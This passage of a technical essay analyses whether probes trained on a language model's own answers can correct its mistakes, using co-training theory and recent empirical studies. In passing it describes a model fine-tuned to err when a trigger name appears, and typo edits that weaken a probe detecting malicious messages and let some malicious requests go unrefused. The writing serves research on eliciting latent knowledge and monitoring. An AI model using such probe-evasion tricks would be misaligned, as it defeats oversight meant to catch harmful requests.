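Some forms of co-training would actively search for the copying probe. Dasgupta and colleagues offer their bound as a justification for Collins and Singer's proposal to train two classifiers to agree as often as possible on unlabelled data. Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest an algorithm that starts from a few seed rules and adds one feature at a time, guided by the bound. With activations and greedy answers as the two views, such an algorithm could not get disagreement lower than a probe that copies the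 answers, which already has none.

With independent views, training for agreement would lead to the truth. Suppose a classifier on the second view has error rate e, both on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. It disagrees with the model when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

0.1 · (1 − e) + 0.9 · e = 0.1 + 0.8e.

Disagreement with the model is lowest when e is zero. The perfect classifier disagrees with the model on 100 questions, and every imperfect classifier on that view disagrees with it on more. When the second view is the activations, the perfect classifier no longer has the lowest disagreement, because a probe can be wrong on exactly the questions the model gets wrong.

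Suppose a probe corrects c of the model's 100 mistakes and makes n new ones. It is wrong on 100 − c + n questions and disagrees with the model on c + n. An algorithm that minimises disagreement therefore penalises a correction as much as a new mistake. A probe that corrected 30 mistakes and made no new ones would cut the error from 10% to 7%, but it would score worse than a copy of the model, because it would disagree with the model on 3% of questions and the copy would disagree on none.

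The probe can copy the model only if it can express g. A simple probe on an early layer may be unable to, but even a linear probe can express g from the model's final vector. The model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, so the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores is also a weighted sum of them. A linear probe that uses the weights for this difference reproduces every answer.

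If the probe does become a copy of the other classifier, each assigns the labels that the other would have assigned itself, and co-training turns into self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions. A classifier that reads only one-token answers couldn't improve much even if the probe weren't a copy, because it can only keep the model's answer, reverse it, or always give the same one.

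Low disagreement is therefore a good sign only if the views are independent enough. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) treats the two as separate factors. It argues that co-training helps more when the views disagree less often about pseudo-labels, and also when they are closer to conditional independence, because agreement then more likely reflects the true label than shared errors. A copying probe has the lowest possible disagreement because it repeats all of the model's answers, including the errors.

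### A related problem in eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers who try to find out what a model has worked out internally face a similar problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it predicts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A thief could tamper with the camera, so the people in charge also want to know whether the diamond will be safe. They train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Human evaluators supply the training answers for scenarios they understand.

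Two different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator answers from what the predictor has inferred about the room. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so skilfully that a person couldn't notice, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator says the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues note that if the evaluators make a mistake in the training answers, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

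The copying probe has the same advantage over an accurate one. Its labels come from the model instead of from people, so it reproduces the model's mistakes instead of theirs. It also needs less computation than the human simulator, which has to reconstruct how a person would interpret the video. The copying probe only has to read off the answer the model already computes. A training penalty on extra computation might therefore discourage a human simulator but have almost no effect on a copying probe.

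Removing the mistakes from the training data wouldn't fully solve either problem. Even if the evaluators are always right, both reporters give identical answers on the training scenarios, so they fit the training data equally well. Likewise, if an expert deleted the model's 100 wrong answers, a copying probe and a perfect one would agree on all 900 that remained. The probe that training finds would then depend on which is easier to learn from the activations.

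Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a case of this kind. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In an addition task, for example, a model would accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts. Since the model answers those correctly, a probe could learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on middle layers mostly matched the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

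This is encouraging, because training could have selected a probe that copied the model's output and usually didn't. But the probes learned from correct labels, so a probe that followed the truth also fit its training data. In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 pseudo-labels are wrong, and an accurate probe would disagree with all 100. The models Mallen and colleagues built were also able to produce the right answer, since they gave it whenever the name was Alice. A model that has never learned about grapefruit juice and simvastatin may have no correct answer in its activations.

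### Isn't every classifier deterministic?

One might object that the proof rules out too much. In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the classifiers that read web pages and links are also deterministic, and choosing a page fixes both its text and the links to it. If determinism destroys independence, those two views should not have been independent either.

However, the proof relies on one view being a function of the other, not only on both classifiers being deterministic. The text of a course page and the links to it reflect choices by different people. If these choices are unrelated among course pages, the views are independent given the label, and drawing a page at random supplies all the randomness the definition needs.

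Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which the assumption holds exactly. A context-free grammar builds sentences by replacing symbols, such as one for "noun phrase", with words or further symbols. It replaces each symbol without regard to what surrounds it, so the resulting phrase and its context are independent given the symbol. Real language only approximates this. The words around a name depend on whether it refers to a person, an organisation or a place, but also on many other facts about whatever it names.

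Blum and Mitchell also proposed using co-training to find television segments that show the US president, with the picture as one view and the sound as the other. These views fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bad camera angle that hides the president's face or applause that drowns out the voice. Suppose we replaced the picture with an automatic transcript of the sound. The transcript would miss the president's words whenever applause covered them, and a classifier that uses it would label those segments as not showing the president. An audio classifier trained on these labels could learn that applause means the president is absent. The transcript's mistakes aren't random noise for the audio classifier, because the applause that causes them is also in its input.

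A greedy answer is derived from the activations, as the transcript is from the sound. Whatever led the model to answer no about simvastatin was already in the activations, and no later step adds a separate source of variation. Sampling does add one, but that alone doesn't make sampling useful.

The objection is still partly right. Two classifiers that both read the full text of a question have identical views. The proof applies to them too, with g as the identity function, so their views are independent given the label only if the label determines the entire question. Their errors can still be independent, as in the example above, where the second classifier was wrong on one question in ten whether or not the model was right. Independent views would guarantee independent errors for any classifiers trained on them. Activations and answers have no such guarantee, because g is a classifier on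 the activations and shares all of the model's mistakes. Another probe on the same activations might share only some of them, and finding out how many requires checking its answers against true labels or making further assumptions.

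## Can random sampling or added noise supply the missing independence?

Random sampling makes a model's answers less dependent on its activations, but the size of this effect varies with which questions the model is unsure about. The dependence disappears only if the model is equally reliable on every question with the same correct answer. A probe is then unnecessary, because asking the model each question several times would reveal the correct answers.

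### The answer as a function plus noise

To sample a token, a program needs only the model's probabilities and some random numbers. A method called the Gumbel-max trick keeps the two apart. The model's final layer gives every token v a score s(v), and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The program draws a separate random number u(v) for each token and outputs the token with the highest total:

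B = the token v for which s(v) + u(v) is largest.

Each u(v) is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, by a standard theorem that Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*.

On the simvastatin question, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "yes" a probability of 0.3, so the score of "no" is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model answers "yes" whenever the noise favors "yes" by more than this difference. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how to store the noise and replay it on an altered prompt. Replaying it on the original prompt would give the same answer, because the scores and the noise together determine the answer.

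Sampling software may use another procedure, but any procedure with the same probabilities produces the same statistical relationship between activations and answers. We can therefore write any sampled answer as B = g(A, U), where A is the activations at the end of the question and U is noise independent of the question and its correct answer. For a longer reply, U includes the noise for every token.

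### Two models with the same error rate

Under sampling, H(B | A, Y), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know the activations and the label, is no longer zero. It comes only from the noise, and the label tells us nothing about the noise. We can therefore drop Y from this term, and the dependence between the views becomes

I(A; B | Y) = H(B | Y) − H(B | A).

H(B | A) is the randomness of the answer to a single question, averaged over all questions.

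Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on each of the 1,000 questions. Then H(B | A) is 0.469 bits, the same as H(B | Y), and the dependence is zero. The model makes about 100 mistakes in each run, but on different questions each time. Nothing in the activations indicates which questions it will get wrong, so the wrong pseudo-labels are random noise for a probe.

Another model is certain and right on 800 questions and picks yes or no at even odds on the other 200, 100 of them in each half. It is also wrong 10% of the time, so H(B | Y) is again 0.469 bits. Given the activations, its answers have no entropy on the 800 questions and one bit each on the 200, so H(B | A) is 0.2 bits. The dependence is 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.269 bits, because the activations show which questions the model is unsure about.

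A flexible probe trained on enough sampled answers will approach π(a), the probability that the model answers yes when its activations are a. For the first model, π(a) is 0.9 when the correct answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, so rounding it gives the label. For the second model, π(a) is one half on all 200 uncertain questions, so more data won't settle any of them. These random answers don't bias the probe toward the wrong answer, though, and a simple probe might even apply a pattern it learned from the other 800 questions to these 200.

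### Why exact independence makes the probe unnecessary

If A and B are independent given the label, then π(a), the probability of a yes given the activations, has one value for all questions whose correct answer is yes and one value for all the others. If the output carries any information about the label, these two values differ, and a cut-off between them separates the classes perfectly.

We can read π(a) from the model's final layer for one-token answers and estimate it by sampling for longer ones. When the model is right 90% of the time on each question, a majority vote over 5 samples is wrong on about 9 questions in 1,000, and a vote over 11 samples is wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000. If both values of π(a) are below one half, as with the syllabus rule, the vote needs a lower cut-off.

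Near-independence has a similar consequence. By Pinsker's inequality, the average squared distance between π(a) and its class average is at most 0.35 times the dependence in bits. If the dependence is 0.01 bits and the class averages are 0.9 and 0.1, π(a) is on the wrong side of one half for at most about 2% of the questions. So the closer sampling gets to the independence that the co-training theorem requires, the better the model's own probabilities already work as a classifier.

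Voting over repeated samples fails when the model favours the wrong answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this for voters whose chance of being right depends on a shared circumstance. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the circumstance pushes everyone's chance of being right below one half. Here the voters are the samples and the circumstance is the question, so taking more samples will only make a majority for the model's "no" about simvastatin more likely.

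The same work shows that correlation limits the benefit of adding voters. If γ is the correlation between two voters' being right, the vote share of any number of them varies at least as much as that of 1/γ independent voters. The table applies this to three models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Model | Dependence | Votes are worth at most | Error after many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.9 on every question | 0 bits | no limit | 0% |
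| Certain and right on 800, even odds on 200 | 0.269 bits | 2.25 independent votes | 10% |
| Certain on all, wrong on 100 | 0.469 bits | 1 vote | 10% |

### When each question gets only one sample

One could reply that resampling isn't always possible or practical. A company may have kept only one run per question, with its activations, from a model it no longer operates. Or each run may take a lot of compute, for example if the model works for an hour before it reaches a verdict. A probe needs only a single pass over the question.

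This reply is weak for one-token answers, because the recorded final vector already gives π(a). It is stronger when a verdict follows long reasoning. The probability of each verdict is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, and no single vector in the model gives it directly. Voting over 11 samples of 200 tokens each would take 2.2 million tokens for the 1,000 questions. A probe could train on one sample per question, using 200,000 tokens, and then predict the usual verdict on new questions before the model starts to reason. If it fits the samples well, it will approximate a long vote with a fraction of the tokens. It will also repeat the vote's errors, except where a simple probe happens to generalise better than the model.

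Sampling can supply the missing independence only if the activations come from the end of the question, before the reasoning begins. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled the small model Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each of 198 hard science questions. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the letter it gave was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next best one. The randomness had come from the earlier reasoning. Activations from just before the verdict would therefore determine it almost completely, and nearly all the dependence would return.

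### How often models repeat their mistakes

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer. In one test, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model, given a flawed prompt, from 14.9% to 23.4%. So some of its errors were random, though later studies found many errors that were not random.

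In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer as greedy decoding. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models get larger, random sampling changes the answer in a smaller share of their errors.

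Probes also had more trouble detecting these repeated errors, even when trained with correct labels. On science questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92, but the AUROC was only 0.79 for self-consistent errors. A probe trained on the model's own answers is unlikely to do better than these supervised probes, because every self-consistent error becomes a wrong pseudo-label.

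High agreement can be a poor sign of accuracy in larger models too. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected in a graduate course, with 50 samples per question, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

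Reasoning before answering makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match, but it also reduces the number of questions the model usually gets wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, five benchmarks and eight samples per problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Any two wrong answers to a yes/no question match, so the relevant measure there is how many questions the model usually gets wrong. With reasoning on, the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

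Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used a simulation to test whether samples are independent of one another once the question is fixed. They estimated how often a model gives each answer to a question, drew independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the agreement on wrong answers with the real data. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the real agreement. The formula B = g(A, U) predicts this result, since samples from one prompt differ only in their noise. Everything they have in common comes from the question, and hence from the activations.

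The simulation reproduced only 59% to 93% of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data that Ding collected. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the shortfall comes from the model or from how the data were collected. Different prompts are one possible reason, because a new prompt changes the activations as well as the noise.

Sampling adds almost no randomness to some models' answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predicted the votes of individual people. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Claude's sampled predictions are therefore nearly as dependent on its activations as greedy ones would be.

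*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) provides contrary evidence from GPT-5, which was sampled five times on each of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. The paper describes the errors of leading models as deterministic, but its figures show that a vote over the samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 first-sample errors and introduced no new ones, so most of these errors were sampling noise. In a separate run with one sample per question, GPT-5 got 98.8% right, compared with 99.0% for the vote, so voting may help less than the 18 corrections suggest. In any case, the vote had already fixed the errors that co-training could have treated as noise.

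### Noise inside the network

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero, is another possible source of randomness. It is usually used only during training, but one could leave it on while the model answers. Its effect on independence depends on where it acts relative to the layer the probe reads.

If the noise enters below the layer the probe reads, it changes both views. Under greedy decoding, the answer is a function of that run's activations, so the proof of dependence still applies. If the noise enters above that layer, it changes only the answer, and the formula for sampling applies. We could then run the model several times with new noise each time and take a vote, which would again make the probe unnecessary if independence were exact. Mistakes that come from missing knowledge will usually remain with either kind of noise.

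We could also add noise only to the copy of the activations that the probe reads. This reduces the dependence, but it usually also removes information about the correct answers. For example, if we erase the activations completely for a random half of the questions, both the dependence and that information fall by half. Under greedy decoding, the probe is left with about 500 usable questions, of which about 50 have wrong pseudo-labels, the same error rate as before. Milder noise would help only if it hid what marks the model's mistakes more than it hid what separates yes from no, and we have no particular reason to expect that of random noise.

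### Rewording the question

Rewording the question seems more promising because it can break the nesting. If the model answers one version of a question while we record activations from another, the answer is no longer a function of those activations, so the greedy proof doesn't apply directly. But if both views come from the same reworded prompt, they are still nested.

Even if each view uses a different wording, both still depend on the same question. If the question can still be identified from the activations, exact independence again requires the probability of a yes over random rewordings to be the same for all questions with the same label. A vote over rewordings would then recover the labels. Where the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it is likely to be wrong in every wording.

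The GPT-4.1 data support this, because the 53 people wrote their own prompts. Ding defines "confidently wrong" as at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of samples correct. By that definition, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for everyone who tried them. But on average only two or three people tried each question in a given condition, so this did not test many different wordings.

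Images let us change the presentation without any risk of changing the meaning. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a program to draw the same data as a chart in eight styles, then asked three vision-language models about each version, with greedy decoding. The answer changed between styles on 59% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model. For all three models, a vote over the eight versions was more accurate than a vote over eight random samples from one version, so changing the input exposed errors that sampling left in place.

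When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own consensus answers, however, accuracy fell in all five replication runs. They attribute the drop to training that rewards agreement and so concentrates the errors on a single wrong answer. They also cite an earlier study that reported gains on natural images.

The theory also shows why yes/no questions are a bad case. If a model's wrong answers are split equally among at least two alternatives, no wrong answer gets more than half of the votes in the long run, so a consensus above one half must be right. If they are split equally among at least three, a consensus above one third is enough. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so no level of agreement guarantees that the consensus is right.

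### Typing errors

Typing errors can disturb a probe while barely affecting the model's answer. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters in prompts with letters from neighbouring keys and measured how far the activation vectors turned. At the misspelt token, the average angle was between 43 and 56 degrees in three models. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

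They then tested a linear probe that reads the last token of a user's message in Llama-3.1-8B and predicts whether the message is malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages. After an average of 3.3 small edits per message, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. A more flexible classifier at the same position lost 12.5 percentage points, close to the linear probe's 12.0. Probes that combined information from all positions lost at most 0.5 points.

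The models mostly interpreted the misspelt messages correctly. When one prompt asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama asked whether the user meant France and answered Paris, although the vector at the last token had turned by 44 degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared all three models' responses to clean and misspelt prompts, and judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. The responses themselves were equivalent in 77% of pairs. They differed more often when every second word had a typo, and the model then failed to refuse some malicious requests.

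In co-training, this noise mostly affects the probe rather than the model's answers. It gives the probe new errors that the model doesn't share, so the two disagree more often, but the pseudo-labels stay much the same. If the model is wrong about simvastatin, it will probably still be wrong when the question misspells it as "simvastatim". The misspelling makes the probe's task harder without giving it a better label to learn from.

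David and colleagues also found that the damage is easy to repair. Training the same probe on misspelt messages as well reduced its loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and reading the activations at its end reduced the loss to 0.6 points. By then the disturbance had faded, but the information about the user's intent remained. In the running example, such a repair would remove the probe's extra errors but leave the model's 100 wrong pseudo-labels unchanged.

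## Which weaker conditions can nested views still meet?

Later theorems show that co-training can work under weaker conditions than conditional independence. The main replacement, expansion, still fails for greedy outputs and activations if the probe can be any function of the activations. It can hold if the probe is too simple to reproduce the distinctions the outputs make. A more recent theory doesn't require two views, and guarantees corrections when the model's wrong answers lie close to right ones and the probe has to treat close questions alike.

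### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, relaxed independence to weak dependence. In the form that Balcan and colleagues give it, we look only at examples whose true label is yes. Let S be any set of values of the first view and T any set of values of the second. Independence would make T exactly as likely among the examples in S as among all of them. Weak dependence only requires that

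Pr[T | S] ≥ λ · Pr[T]

for some fixed λ above zero. The first view may make a value of the second rarer, by a factor of at most 1/λ, but it can't rule that value out.

A single pass of co-training then still works. For example, if λ is one half and a classifier trained on the second view of the examples in S misses 1% of them, the inequality implies that it misses at most 2% of all positive examples, however small the share of positive examples in S.

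To test the condition on nested views, suppose for now that the model in the running example uses greedy decoding, gets every verdict right and adds a one-sentence explanation. Of its 500 replies to questions whose correct answer is yes, 100 mention an enzyme. Let S be the set of these 100 replies, and T the set of activations that produce the other 400. T covers 80% of the 500 questions, but its probability given S is zero, so no positive λ satisfies the condition.

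### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues went further. In their analysis, a classifier is either confident that the label is yes or has no opinion. The positive examples are ε-expanding if every pair of confident sets, one per view, satisfies

Pr[exactly one view is confident] ≥ ε · min(Pr[both are confident], Pr[neither is confident]).

If both classifiers are sure about many examples and neither is sure about many others, the condition requires a fair number of examples on which only one classifier is sure. On these examples, that classifier can teach the other. The condition resembles a standard property of well-connected graphs, that many edges cross any split of the graph into two parts.

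Expansion also determines how fast the loop progresses. In each round, both learners train on all the examples on which at least one classifier was confident. The share of examples on which both are confident grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round as long as it is no larger than the share on which neither is. After that, the share on which at least one is not confident halves at least every 8/ε rounds. The proof assumes that the learners are never wrong when they are confident. This is true of a learner that draws the smallest rectangle around its positive examples, if the true class is a rectangle.

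Views can be heavily dependent and still expand. In one example from Balcan and colleagues, the first view is a random point in a d-dimensional rectangle, and the second is the same point with one randomly chosen coordinate redrawn. With d = 100, the views share 99 of their 100 coordinates, and weak dependence fails. But the pair is still expanding, with ε on the order of 1/d, because the redrawn coordinate lets confidence spread to new examples in each round.

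### Why greedy outputs don't expand

Under greedy decoding, the activations determine the output. For any set of outputs on which the text classifier is confident, the probe could be confident on exactly the activations that lead to those outputs. Then, on every example, either both classifiers are confident or neither is. The left side of the inequality is therefore zero, and the right side is positive unless the text classifier is confident about all positive examples or none.

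In the enzyme example, a text classifier may have learned from the expert's labels to associate replies that mention an enzyme with a yes. If the probe is confident on the matching activations, both are confident on the same 100 questions and neither is confident on the other 400. The loop then stops because neither can supply a label that the other lacks, leaving 80% of the positive questions unlabelled.

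With an unrestricted probe, the inequality can hold only if every positive example gets the same output, such as a bare "yes" that is always correct. The text classifier is then confident about all positive examples or none, so the inequality holds trivially.

Balcan and colleagues point out that requiring every pair of sets to expand is slightly too strict, because co-training may never encounter a rare pair that doesn't expand. With nested views, however, training leads towards such a pair. The probe is first trained on the activations whose outputs the text classifier is sure about, and a cautious, flexible learner that fits these activations well ends up close to the matching set.

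Sampling can restore expansion. In the earlier example, the model is certain and right on 800 questions and picks yes or no with equal probability on the other 200. Among the 500 questions whose correct answer is yes, it is certain on 400 and undecided on 100. Suppose one classifier is confident whenever the sampled answer is yes, and a probe is confident on the 400 certain questions. Of these 500 questions, on average, both are confident on 400, only the first is confident on 50, and neither is confident on 50. No other pair of confident sets gives a smaller ε, so expansion holds with ε = 1. But this model's answers are sometimes wrong, which violates another assumption of the theorem.

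### Limiting what the probe can express

Balcan and colleagues also define a weaker version of expansion, which applies only to pairs of sets that the two learners' possible classifiers can pick out, and they prove their main result for this version. If no available probe can pick out the activations behind the enzyme replies, that pair of sets doesn't have to expand.

Suppose the activations of the 500 positive questions form ten clusters of 50, none of which contains a negative question, and the probe can only accept or reject whole clusters. In each cluster, ten of the replies mention an enzyme, and the text classifier is confident about those 100 replies. This gives the probe ten positive examples in every cluster, so it labels all 500 questions in one round. For this text classifier, expansion is weakest when the probe is confident on eight clusters. Both are then confident on 80 questions,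 neither is on 80, and exactly one is on 340, so the views still expand comfortably.

The probe's limitation helps here. Its clusters cut across the distinction that the outputs make, so it can't stop at the same confident set as the text classifier. The clusters must still separate yes from no, because the theorem requires that the learner be able to produce the correct classifier. A suitable probe class therefore contains the correct classifier but not the text classifier's confident sets. Such a class may not exist for a given model and layer. At the final layer, as we saw, even a linear probe can reproduce the model's choice between "yes" and "no".

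### What wrong outputs do to the loop

These results also assume that each view determines the label, and the model's wrong answers violate this. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, describe the assumption as common to all earlier analyses, although Blum and Mitchell's second theorem avoids it by relying on independence.

Balcan and colleagues offer a rough calculation for views that disagree on a share η of the examples. Let p be the share of positive examples that the classifiers confidently label positive, and f the share of negative examples that they confidently label positive. Each round increases p by about ε · p(1 − p) and f by about ε · f(1 − f), except that a share η of each increase goes to the other class. If half of the examples are positive, accuracy is (p + 1 − f)/2, so it improves as long as p grows faster than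 f. The two grow equally fast when p + f = 1. Beyond that point, accuracy falls because nearly all the positive examples are already confidently labeled, while the number of false positives is still growing.

They saw this pattern in a simulation with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view. Each cluster in the first view had links to three clusters in the second, and a share η of the links led to the wrong class. With η at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, accuracy rose and then dropped. So even with good expansion, one has to stop the loop before accuracy drops. The simulation placed the wrong links at random, whereas a greedy model's activations determine its mistakes.

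### A teacher that is a function of the input

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a setting closer to this one. A student trains on pseudo-labels from a teacher, which is a fixed function of the input and may mislabel some examples and decline to label others. Lang and colleagues reject the usual models of random label noise because the pseudo-label for any input is either always right or always wrong. The same is true of greedy answers if we take the activations as the input. The language model's last step is then the teacher, and the probe is the student. Lang and colleagues mainly have in mind a student more capable than its teacher, which a probe usually isn't, but their proofs don't use this assumption.

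Consider only the questions with one correct answer, say yes. Write α for the share that the model gets wrong, d for the share on which the probe disagrees with the model, and u for the share of the model's mistakes that the probe corrects. For yes/no labels, the probe's true error is then exactly

e = d + α − 2αu.

A probe that corrects nothing has u = 0, so its error is α plus any new mistakes it makes. To guarantee an improvement, we need a reason u can't be small. The theory derives one from three ingredients.

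The first is a neighbourhood for every question, a set of other questions that count as similar. It could contain all questions whose activation vectors lie within some distance of its own, or all fluent rewordings of it. The only formal requirement is symmetry, which means that if question A is a neighbour of question B, then B is also a neighbour of A.

A probe is robust at a question if it gives the same answer to all of that question's neighbours. We write ρ for the share of questions at which it isn't robust. The correct classifier needs to be robust too, so neighbours should mostly share a correct answer. "Does grapefruit juice interact with simvastatin?" and "Is it safe to drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin?" use similar words but have opposite answers, so they shouldn't be treated as neighbours.

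The third ingredient is a new version of expansion, which links the model's right answers to its wrong ones. For any probe in the class, consider the questions on which the model is right and the probe is both right and robust. If these make up a share v of all the questions the model gets right, and v is above some small threshold q, this condition requires their neighbours to include more than a share cv of the questions the model gets wrong. Since the probe is robust on the original questions, it gives these neighbours the same, correct answer, so it corrects at least a share cv of the model's mistakes.

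The copying probe limits when this condition can hold. If the copying probe is robust and right at a question, the model answers all the neighbours correctly, because the probe's answers are the model's, so the question reaches no mistakes. If the class contains the copying probe, c can therefore be positive only if such questions make up no more than a share q of the model's right answers, which means that nearly every right answer would need a wrong one close by.

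### The correction bound

Combining the lower bound on u with the formula for e gives the tighter form of the main correction theorem of Lang and colleagues. With k = c / (1 − α + cα),

e ≤ (d − (2k − 1)α + 2kαρ) / (1 − 2kα).

It applies to probes that disagree with the model, or fail to be robust, on at most a share 1 − q − α of the questions. In the running example, α is 0.1. For a fully robust probe that disagrees with the model on 10% of the questions, the bound is 0% if c = 1, 3.3% if c = 0.85 and 10.6% if c = 0.5. If c = 0, the bound is d + α = 20%, the highest error a probe can have if it disagrees with the model on 10% of the questions and the model is wrong on 10%.

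Earlier results required the classifier to be robust to every neighbour on most examples. A real probe is unlikely to meet this condition if the neighbourhoods are large. Lang and colleagues prove the same bound for a probe that may answer a small share of a question's neighbours differently, provided that expansion still holds when we ignore a correspondingly small share of the links. If a probe answers a random neighbour differently 1% of the time on average, then it answers more than a tenth of the neighbours differently for at most 10% of the questions. Setting ρ to 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to the bound when c = 1.

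They also restate a theorem by Wei and colleagues that starts from the model's mistakes instead. If wrongly answered questions have many correctly answered neighbours, a robust probe that repeats a mistake will also be wrong on those neighbours. The pseudo-labels are right there, so the probe will disagree with them. The theorem requires expansion above α/(1 − α), or 0.11 in the running example. It also applies only to probes whose disagreement with the model is already low, whereas the first bound requires only a positive c.

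Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave it no label. The student, much like a probe, was a linear classifier on vectors from SentenceBERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Paraphrases served as neighbours. The table gives the results for reviews that the teacher labelled. The student's results are from the worst of five training runs.

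| True label | Teacher's error | Measured c | Student's disagreement with teacher | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound fell below the teacher's error only for negative reviews, which was also the only class where the student improved on the teacher. This is a good match, but it covers only two classes in one data set. The values of c are also optimistic. Finding the probe with the worst expansion is intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained students on many samples and took the lowest value. The published bounds follow from the formula with ρ set to zero, as if the student were robust everywhere. Measuring c also requires correct labels to identify which pseudo-labels are wrong.

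A second theorem covers examples without pseudo-labels, such as those on which a co-training classifier isn't confident. It requires these examples to have neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly pseudo-labelled examples. On the film reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, below the theorem's bounds of 37% and 33%.

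### Blum and Mitchell's case as a special case

The theory contains the original co-training guarantee. Suppose the teacher sees only the first view and the student only the second. Lang and colleagues define two examples as neighbours if their second views are identical. The student can't tell neighbours apart, so it is robust everywhere and ρ is zero. By independence, the teacher's error rate among examples with the same label is the same for every value of the second view. Whatever share of the rightly labelled examples we collect, their neighbours include the same share of the wrongly labelled ones. So c = 1 and q = 0, and the bound becomes

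e ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α).

A classifier with independent errors and a 10% error rate disagrees with the model on 18% of the questions. The formula gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 10%. The bound by Dasgupta and colleagues was 28% for the same pair, but it didn't require knowing the model's error rate.

With activations as the second view, the same definition of neighbours doesn't help. Different prompts almost surely have different activations, so every question is its own only neighbour. No question with a right answer then has a neighbour with a wrong one, so c is zero and we are back at d + α. We can choose larger neighbourhoods, but then the probe isn't automatically robust, as it would be with independent views. The robustness has to come from limits on the probe.

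### Errors scattered among similar questions

Suppose the 500 questions whose correct answer is yes consist of 50 groups of ten closely related questions. The model answers nine questions in each group correctly and one wrongly. The other half of the data has the same structure. If neighbours are questions in the same group, a robust probe has to give the same answer to every question in a group. Any group that the probe gets right contains one of the model's mistakes, so c = 1.

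The probe with the lowest disagreement now agrees with the model's nine right answers in every group. It disagrees with the model on the other 10% of the questions, and its error is zero, as the bound predicts. A probe that gets one of the 50 groups wrong disagrees with the model on the nine right answers in that group and on the single mistake in each of the other 49. That is 58 of the 500 questions, or 11.6%. The bound is then (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 2%, which equals the true error, since the probe is wrong on one group of the 50.

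If we had a list of the groups, we could get the same result by taking a vote within each. The probe works without a list, as long as its capacity is too limited to separate one question from nine very similar ones.

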